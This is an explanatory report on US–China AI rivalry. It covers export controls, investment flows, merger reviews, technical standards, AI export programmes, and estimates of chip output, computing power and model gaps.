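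American venture investment in China had already collapsed when President Biden signed the executive order in August 2023. According to PitchBook, which tracks venture deals, it fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, and had reached only $1.2 billion in 2023 by early August. Investors may have expected restrictions, but they had other reasons to leave. China had punished several of its largest internet companies since late 2020, and the ride-hailing company Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in 2022 under Chinese pressure. The Treasury rule probably does more to keep American money from returning than it did to drive it out.

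### State funds and stock markets

The Chinese government has plenty of money to replace the investment that left. Its main chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. The third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. That is more than all the AI deals with American participation raised in seven years. In January 2025, the third fund helped set up a separate 60 billion yuan fund for AI.

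State funding has drawbacks. Chinese authorities began investigating several Big Fund managers for corruption in 2022, and a Wuhan chip factory project that had been promised more than 100 billion yuan collapsed without making any chips. State investors often require founders to buy back the investors' shares if the company misses a target, which discourages risky projects.

Between 5 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the chip designers Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren and the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax also raised a combined $3.6 billion or so through initial public offerings in Shanghai or Hong Kong. Moore Threads' shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading.

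Moore Threads, Biren and Zhipu were already on the Entity List and still raised money, though the listing limits what they can buy with it. Biren could use an extra billion dollars to hire engineers, but not to get TSMC to make its chips or SK Hynix to sell it memory. In the terms of the economic model, one investor's money is a very good substitute for another's, so money is a much weaker chokepoint than chips.

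### Mergers and antitrust cases

China's market regulator can review a merger between two foreign companies if each has annual sales of at least 800 million yuan (about $120 million) in China and their combined sales are large enough. Most large chip companies meet this test. They could merge without approval, but they would risk penalties in a market that few of them could do without.

China's regulator can stop a deal by not approving it before the deadline. Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP for this reason in July 2018 and paid NXP $2 billion in compensation. This happened during a trade dispute in which the United States had also banned sales to ZTE. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of Israel's Tower Semiconductor in August 2023 for the same reason and paid $353 million.

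Synopsys did win China's approval for its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China had delayed its decision after the United States cut off sales of chip design software. China approved the deal on 14 July, 12 days after BIS lifted the ban, on conditions that included honouring existing contracts with Chinese customers.

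Conditions like these can create legal problems for a company years later. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later barred Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips. China's antitrust regulator opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, and said in September 2025 that the company had broken antitrust law.

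A fine would probably not hurt Nvidia much. In 2015 China fined Qualcomm $975 million, or 8% of its Chinese sales in 2013. Nvidia had roughly $17 billion of Chinese sales in its 2025 financial year, so a fine at the same rate would be about $1.4 billion, around 1% of its total revenue. An open investigation is more useful to China than a fine, because officials can threaten to do more or offer to drop it.

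China announced its finding against Nvidia while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. It opened an investigation of Qualcomm on 10 October 2025, the day after it expanded its rare-earth controls. After the truce, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

MOFCOM can also use its unreliable entity list to punish companies that help the United States enforce its controls. In October 2025 the ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes apart Huawei's chips to find out who made them, and barred Chinese organisations from sharing information with it. But the list has little effect on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell their models in China.

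### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as sorting job applications, without step-by-step instructions. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The company then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which let its parent company get around American limits on investment, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

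On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The order was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the order as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

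Those rules cover "indirect" investment in China and define control broadly enough to include influence over a company's staff or technology. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks officials disregarded Manus's Singapore headquarters because the company had developed its technology in China with Chinese engineers and data. He also suggests that transferring the technology to Meta may have needed an export licence. The commission gave no reasons, so Zhou's explanations are informed guesses.

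Meta did not contest the order, even though it had already paid and Manus employees had joined its staff. It had good reason to comply because Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on Facebook and Instagram. In August, Manus told users that it had to delete some data created since 29 December 2025 and gave them until 24 August to download it, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order could not remove the knowledge Meta's engineers had gained from Manus employees.

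Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund, agreed to buy Meta's stake in Manus for roughly what Meta had paid, according to press reports relayed by 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). They seem to have got a bargain, because Manus's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million when Meta bought its stake to between $400 million and $500 million by June. At Meta's multiple of 20 times revenue, the price would have been $8 billion to $10 billion, though a buyer might not have paid that much because Meta's advertising system had contributed to the growth.

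The case makes American investment in Chinese start-ups less attractive, because a sale to a large American company was one of the main ways for investors to get their money back. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026), around the time of the order Chinese officials also told Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. Washington and Beijing are now discouraging many of the same deals, so it will be hard to separate the effects of each country's rules in future investment figures.

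Manus has been able to raise money without American investors. On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million, nearly seven times the size of the Benchmark round. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars, reported that the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the funding. Manus has considered a new structure based in China that would allow it to sell shares in Hong Kong, but it will not start that process before 2027.

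## Technical standards and exported technology packages

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different companies work together, as 5G does for phones and networks. Once a country has built its systems around a standard, changing them is slow and expensive, which gives the companies that wrote the standard a lasting advantage. Both governments want other countries to build on their companies' technology. By late 2026 the United States was promoting packages of American AI products abroad, while China was offering Huawei hardware, open-weight models and membership of a new international organisation.

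### How a standard creates dependence

Many standards include patented inventions, so every company that follows such a standard needs a licence from the patent owners. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, charges up to 3.25% of the first $400 of a 5G phone's price, or at most $13, even if the phone contains none of its chips. Huawei said in 2021 that it would charge no more than $2.50 per phone, so a manufacturer selling 100 million phones a year would owe it up to $250 million.

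Certification helps companies that take part in writing standards. Buyers often insist on products that an independent laboratory has tested against a standard. These companies usually have a product ready for the test, while a competitor with a different design has to change its product first.

Replacing installed equipment costs even more. When the United States told small, mostly rural phone companies to remove their Huawei and ZTE equipment, regulators put the cost at about $5 billion. A developing country with a similar network would have to pay that cost itself.

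A standard brings in royalties and influence over many years, but it seldom lets a government cut anyone off suddenly. An export ban can stop a factory within weeks, whereas users of a standard already have the document, and their equipment keeps working. Patent owners usually promise the standards body that they will license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. An owner that broke this promise would face lawsuits and would need court orders in one country after another to stop sales.

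Export controls can weaken the influence of the country that imposes them. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical details at standards meetings with Huawei's engineers present. Some held back, and BIS had to change its rules in June 2020 so that they could take part. According to TechPowerUp, the restrictions on 5G technology had put American leadership in the field at risk.

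### Who writes the standards

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI systems, and auditors can certify companies against it. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. The first chair worked for Huawei when he took the post, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing.

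About 40 countries, including China and the United States, have one vote each in SC 42. At the main voting stage, a draft needs support from two thirds of the voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a draft. Neither China nor the United States can pass or stop a standard alone, but a country that sends many engineers can write more of the drafts.

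China has used this advantage at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with more than 190 member countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese organisations had submitted 830 technical documents on wired communications in a year, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. ITU standards are voluntary, but many developing countries adopt them because they lack the staff to write their own.

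A proposed standard may not be adopted. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned telecoms companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU design a replacement for the internet's basic protocol, called New IP. They said future uses such as holographic calls would need faster and more reliable connections. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020 that the design included a command to cut an address off from the network.

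Several Western governments objected that New IP would give states too much control over the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocol, replied that it could meet the same needs by improving that protocol. ITU members never agreed to develop New IP, and it was not in the work programme they adopted in March 2022. The ITU normally works by consensus, so a determined minority could block it. Huawei has since pursued some of the ideas under other names.

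Companies write many of the most important AI hardware standards in industry consortia, where governments have no vote. The UALink consortium, for example, develops a standard for connecting AI processors, which its members hope will compete with Nvidia's own technology. Alibaba joined its board in January 2025, along with Apple and Synopsys.

China's best chance of setting standards may be in the wireless networks that will connect robots, vehicles and sensors. According to Rhodium Group, China develops a technology at home, shows that it works and then uses that success to shape global standards. In August 2025 China's State Council called for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, although these targets are vague. Rhodium Group thinks the United States and its allies could respond with security standards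 that exclude Chinese equipment from their networks, which would deprive Chinese companies of some of their richest customers.

### RISC-V, a standard without an owner

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Each command is a pattern of ones and zeros. In the RISC-V instruction set, 00000000011000101000001110110011 is the command to add the numbers in two of the processor's storage slots and put the result in a third. Software prepared for one instruction set does not run directly on a processor that uses another, so programmers and chip designers tend to stay with the sets that already have the most software.

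Intel and AMD control x86, the instruction set that most servers use, and Britain's Arm licenses the one in nearly all smartphones. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing RISC-V in 2010 with Pentagon support. Anyone can use its specification to design a processor without asking permission or paying a fee. Designing a fast one is still difficult, because the specification lists the instructions but not the circuits that carry them out.

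The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains the standard, was originally based in the United States. By 2019 it had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, and some foreign members were worried about American trade restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. The foundation moved to Switzerland in March 2020 and became RISC-V International.

Chinese companies had good reason to want an instruction set that nobody could withhold. Arm suspended business with Huawei for several months in 2019 while it worked out whether its designs fell under American export law. In 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba because it did not expect to get export licences. European companies see the same advantage. Aimar, of the Swiss start-up Synthara, told Swissinfo that companies no longer had to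 depend on an architecture "whose supply the US could restrict".

The Chinese government has encouraged the switch to RISC-V. Eight agencies drafted a policy to promote it across the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese government shifts focus from x86 and Arm CPUs*. In April 2026 the industry ministry made RISC-V a priority for the next five years, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities*. China accounts for half of all RISC-V shipments, according to Valerio's *RISC-V Pivots from Academia to Industrial Heavyweight* (2026). Many of these are cheap controllers for appliances and other devices, so the figure is a poor measure of China's progress in AI. But Alibaba has also introduced the XuanTie C950, a RISC-V chip for cloud and AI computing. Its processor core is reportedly the most powerful of its kind, according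 to Design & Reuse.

In 2023 Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, and other American lawmakers wanted Americans to need an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to TechHQ's *Here’s why restricting China from RISC-V tech would hurt the US*. Rubio said that China was using open-source chip designs "to dodge our sanctions". In November 18 lawmakers asked the Commerce Department for urgent action in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2023).

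The proposed licence would not have taken RISC-V away from China, because American export controls generally do not cover published information and the specification is on the internet. CSET notes that BIS cannot restrict what a Swiss organisation publishes or which Chinese companies help write it. BIS can restrict Americans, and CSET thinks controls on their standards work are probably the only ones that might slow China down. Industry insiders told The China Project that such restrictions would be hard to enforce and could hold back innovation (*U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech*, 2023).

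Restricting American work on RISC-V could also give China more control over the standard. In 2023 about half of RISC-V International's top-tier members were Chinese, and they would have had more influence if American engineers had stayed away. American companies also need RISC-V to keep developing well. Nvidia, for example, expected to ship about a billion small RISC-V processors inside its chips in 2024. In its April 2024 reply to lawmakers, the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*. The department announced no restrictions.

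RISC-V lets Chinese companies such as Alibaba design processors without Arm's permission, but it doesn't free them from other foreign suppliers, since they still need design software, a foundry and often high-bandwidth memory. The standard also does little to weaken Nvidia's CUDA software platform, because customers write their AI software for Nvidia's graphics processors. In July 2025 Nvidia said it would make CUDA work in computers whose main processor uses RISC-V, which could help it keep customers who leave Intel and Arm.

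### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It is now officially the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Groups of companies propose packages that cover every layer from hardware and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats then offer foreign governments and companies what officials call a "menu" of these packages.

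By July 2026 the government had received 78 applications, three times as many as expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they had too few staff for their growing work promoting American business abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). These groups get faster export-control reviews, diplomatic support and priority referrals for federal financing. Federal help is conditional, so these benefits do not guarantee a licence or a loan, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

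*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The choice of Salesforce, an American business software company, illustrates this concern. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it may not need much help finding customers. Federal support would achieve more in a poorer country that could not otherwise afford American technology and might choose Chinese equipment instead.

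The requirement to offer every layer also limits the programme's appeal. A country may want Nvidia's chips but already have a cloud provider, or prefer a free Chinese model. On 30 November the Commerce Department began accepting applications for single deals that do not include every layer.

The largest agreements have come from direct talks with governments in the Persian Gulf. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies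 run.

The Commerce Department values the exports to Qatar at tens of billions of dollars. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 300,000 H200s would cost only $7.5 billion to $9 billion, so Qatar is probably getting newer chips, complete servers or both. The figures are upper limits on what the United States will license, so Qatar may buy less.

The Qatar deal gives the United States far more leverage than a technical standard would, because American companies will operate two thirds of the chips and BIS will monitor who has physical or remote access to all of them. That leverage is also the deal's main drawback for Qatar. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut down two models for all customers. Rhodium Group found that the episode caused a backlash among middle powers that feared losing access to American AI. American diplomats are now trying to persuade other countries to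 depend on American suppliers despite that recent interruption.

### What China offers

China's open-weight models are its strongest product abroad. Its hardware offer is weaker because each Ascend chip that Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

American pressure makes it even harder to export Huawei's Ascend chips. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned companies that using the chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology without a licence. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysia would run DeepSeek's model on 3,000 Ascend chips in a national AI project. The government withdrew the announcement the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

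The World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 produced 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) of intended purchases, 25% more than the year before, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). These were not signed contracts, and the total does not show how much came from abroad.

China has gone further in building an organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined. WAICO plans to train people in developing countries, match buyers with suppliers and support the United Nations' work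 on AI, although it is not part of the UN.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, or about 3.3 billion people, more than two fifths of whom live in China.

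WAICO could eventually help China with standards. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Countries with few AI specialists might adopt these guidelines unchanged. WAICO's 37 members make up about a fifth of the ITU's membership, so they would have influence there if they voted together. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

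WAICO has a treaty, but few of its parts are operating yet. In August it was still settling its leadership. China ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to approve it.

### Buying from both

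A country can join WAICO without committing to Chinese technology. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are members, and all three import enough American AI chips that BIS put them under its new licence requirement in November. Their governments can accept Chinese training and models while their data centres keep buying from Nvidia.

Some buyers combine American and Chinese technology in a single product. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built from Alibaba's Qwen and ran on processors from the American company Cerebras. Singapore's national AI programme had based earlier versions of its South-East Asian language model on models from Meta and Google, but it used Qwen for a version released that November.

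Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly pay for the best closed models for complex tasks and use cheap open-weight models for routine ones. They keep work that involves valuable trade secrets on their own computers.

These combinations give the United States more power over the buyers than they give China, because Washington could stop G42 from getting more American processors, while Beijing could not take Qwen away.

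## What the controls have done to the balance between the two countries

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but that its best models are only six to nine months ahead. American export controls probably explain much of the gap in computing power. It is harder to tell how much they have slowed Chinese AI, or whether they will make China self-sufficient sooner.

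### Processor output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It compares them by converting each chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on total processing performance. A Huawei Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, while the average Nvidia chip of 2026 counts as nearly four. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

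Epoch AI got its figure for Huawei by adding up the memory available to it:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory that is not HBM
- 430,000 with Korean HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 with HBM from CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

The estimate dates from September and may be too high, because CXMT was still making only trial quantities of HBM in late November. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 760,000 H100s.

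Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 processors in 2025, four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave Congress. Foreign parts may explain much of the difference. Huawei used up large stocks of TSMC silicon and Korean memory that year, and Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could make.

Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that favour Huawei. Feith, a former White House official, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much computing power as the whole United States, a comparison that includes American designers other than Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

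### Chips already in place

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei had sold them but not smuggled chips. Rhodium Group uses an older estimate of 15%, for April 2025.

A third method uses customs records, which works because Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips. It shows that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the first half of 2026 the American share rose to 78%, Yam News reported. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips.

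Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. China's total would then be equivalent to roughly 2 million H100s, about as much as Nvidia makes every month in 2026. Camba cites a much lower smuggled share, 6–10%, but only for 2024. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

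The computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes just over two years, so China, with about a seventh of the United States' computing power, has about as much as the United States had two years ago. By the same calculation, Huawei's output is about three and a half years behind Nvidia's.

The gap between individual companies can be even larger. OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 36 times as many as DeepSeek, according to an estimate in 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

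Export controls are only one reason for these gaps. Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers also have less money than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer than American companies.

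### How far Chinese models trail

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Many other estimates compare test scores instead of dates. The Next Web (2026) reports figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure for the autumn.

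| Date | American lead in test scores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 17.5–31.6%, depending on the test | The Next Web |
| March 2026 | 2.7% | The Next Web |
| June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | ChinaTechNews |
| October 2026 | About 3% | China Daily |
| 8 December 2026 | 18 points (65 to 47), or 28% | 虎嗅网 |

The rows are not directly comparable. On an easy test, two models might score 97 and 94 even though one is much better at hard problems. The December figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which had made its index harder. Questions that developers cannot see in advance now make up 60% of the score, and complex tasks for AI agents make up 55%, with some overlap between the two. Chinese models did worse on the new version.

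The change of test does not explain the whole increase. The lead on this index was 4 points in January. It grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as new American models raised the top score by 7 points while the best Chinese score rose by 1. Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

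Still, one good Chinese release could narrow the gap again. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on an earlier version of the index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The scores suggest that the gap generally narrowed from 2023 to the autumn of 2026 and has widened since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months, which would still be well within the range of the past four years.

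### Why the model gap is smaller

China is about two years behind in computing power but only months behind in models. One reason is that Chinese companies can skip many failed experiments by using their limited computing power on methods that American companies have already shown to work. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can further reduce the computing power they need.

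American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, which does not directly improve their models. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they have fewer paying users to serve. A shortage of chips may therefore limit how many people can use a Chinese model before it limits how good the model is.

Some Chinese developers also started with chips they had bought before the controls. DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, had built two data centres by then. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was therefore a poor test of what Chinese companies could do under the controls. The controls should have more effect as these older chips fall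 further behind new ones.

### Do controls slow China or speed it up?

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that China might already lead in AI if the United States had not restricted chips. But a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's small output and the memory shortage of 2026 contradict the executive's claim, but they do not prove CSIS right, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

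China's efforts to replace foreign technology are also older than the controls. The government started its main chip fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 industrial plan a year later. Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after BIS listed the company in 2019 than it had before. It grew about 26% a year from 2014 to 2018, then about 10% a year from 2018 to 2024, rising from 101.5 billion yuan to 179.7 billion. Because the listing reduced Huawei's revenue, research still rose from 14% of sales in 2018 to 21% in 2024.

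Researchers can better estimate the effect of a listing by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones. Suppose listed companies increase their research spending by 20% and unlisted ones by 12%. The difference suggests the listing added 8 percentage points. But if the unlisted companies also spent more because they feared being listed next, the true effect is larger. It could be smaller if BIS listed the most ambitious companies, which might have increased their spending faster anyway.

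**American suppliers.** *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The study found no evidence that they moved their business to the United States or friendly countries. Their shares lost a combined $130 billion in value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

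This study is good evidence that controls cost American suppliers money and reduce trade more than the rules require, but it does not show whether the Chinese customers found substitutes. It also predates most of the AI boom, which has since earned Nvidia far more than it lost in China.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, uses patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. In fields with more separation, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market values. This suggests that they were working hard to replace technology they could once have bought, and benefiting less from the result. But the study shows only a correlation, and Chinese subsidies have encouraged companies to file patents of little value. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms raised research spending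 after the chip controls, but higher spending doesn't show that the research led to working products.

**Domestic equipment.** Press reports in early 2026 said Chinese toolmakers had 35% of their home market in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Rhodium Group's estimate is closer to a quarter. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government required chipmakers to use Chinese machines for at least half the equipment in new production lines. We therefore can't tell from market share alone how much of the effect came from American controls and how much from Chinese industrial policy, though the controls made such a requirement easier to justify.

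Chinese companies have gained the most ground in etching, deposition and cleaning, and very little in lithography, where foreign controls are tightest. A ban gives domestic companies customers, but this helps much less when they are far from having a product to sell.

China's own import limits caused part of its chip shortage in 2026. By May, BIS had approved 879,868 American chips for Chinese customers, with about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output for the year. Most of them never reached Chinese data centres, largely because Beijing held back approval.

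There is stronger evidence that the controls have slowed China than that they have sped it up. Prices and output show shortages of processors, HBM and lithography machines, and Chinese developers complain about them. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less, according to Bloomberg. The controls have probably also brought forward China's independence, but the studies so far do not show by how many years.

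One sign of faster progress would be a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. The cluster would have been fast enough. If each chip managed 100 trillion useful operations per second, the cluster could do the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2 in a week. Keeping 50,000 chips working together is much harder, and DeepSeek failed at training on Huawei's chips in 2025.

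### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in energy. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity while the United States added roughly 50. American data centres still used more electricity that year, 184–231 terawatt-hours compared with an estimated 140 in China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

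China cannot turn its advantage in electricity into more AI computing without more chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Even if Huawei's chips used 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, the company's entire output for 2026 would need only about 3 gigawatts. That is about 1% of the 280 gigawatts of data centres that Rhodium Group thinks China could power by 2030.

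The largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, but limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition threaten their plans, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If American data centres have to wait for power while Chinese chipmakers learn to produce more, the American lead in computing power could start to shrink in the 2030s.

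### The layers below chips

Rhodium Group argues that American policy focuses too much on chips, cloud computing and models, the layers where the United States is strongest. It expects much of AI's later value to come from robots, vehicles and other connected machines. These need Chinese magnets, batteries and components, and companies in China's electronics cities can quickly improve new designs and mass-produce them.

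Rhodium Group thinks only China could become largely self-sufficient in every layer of the AI supply chain. The United States would need its allies to supply minerals, power equipment and devices. Rhodium Group therefore recommends that the United States and its allies pool their demand, so that new factories outside China have enough customers to compete. China is also vulnerable in Rhodium Group's scenario, because its factories need foreign buyers. If rich countries excluded Chinese devices from their networks, those factories could be able to make far more than they can sell.

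Some Chinese analysts also expect their country to do better at using AI than at building the most advanced models. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications specialist, told Tao that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. But Xiang thinks China can match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, thinks a long halt in H200 sales would speed up the move to domestic chips.

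Cheap, widespread AI is a sensible goal for a country short of processors, but December's price figures make it look less secure. Serving hundreds of millions of users also takes many chips. Rhodium Group's argument is strongest if AI spreads into factories over a decade or more, and weaker if the most important advances come within the next few years, because those will depend mainly on computing power.

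### What a delay is worth

Supporters of controls think a lead will matter most when AI can do much of the work of improving AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls have always been about advanced AI rather than chips themselves. Anthropic, which would benefit from the policies it recommends, describes one scenario for 2028 in which the United States tightens its controls and locks in a large lead, and another in which it does not and China stays close.

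AI does a growing part of AI research. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1% to 26%. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a seven-month lead would cover advances that used to take 21 months. A country with seven times its rival's computing power could also run far more AI systems as researchers.

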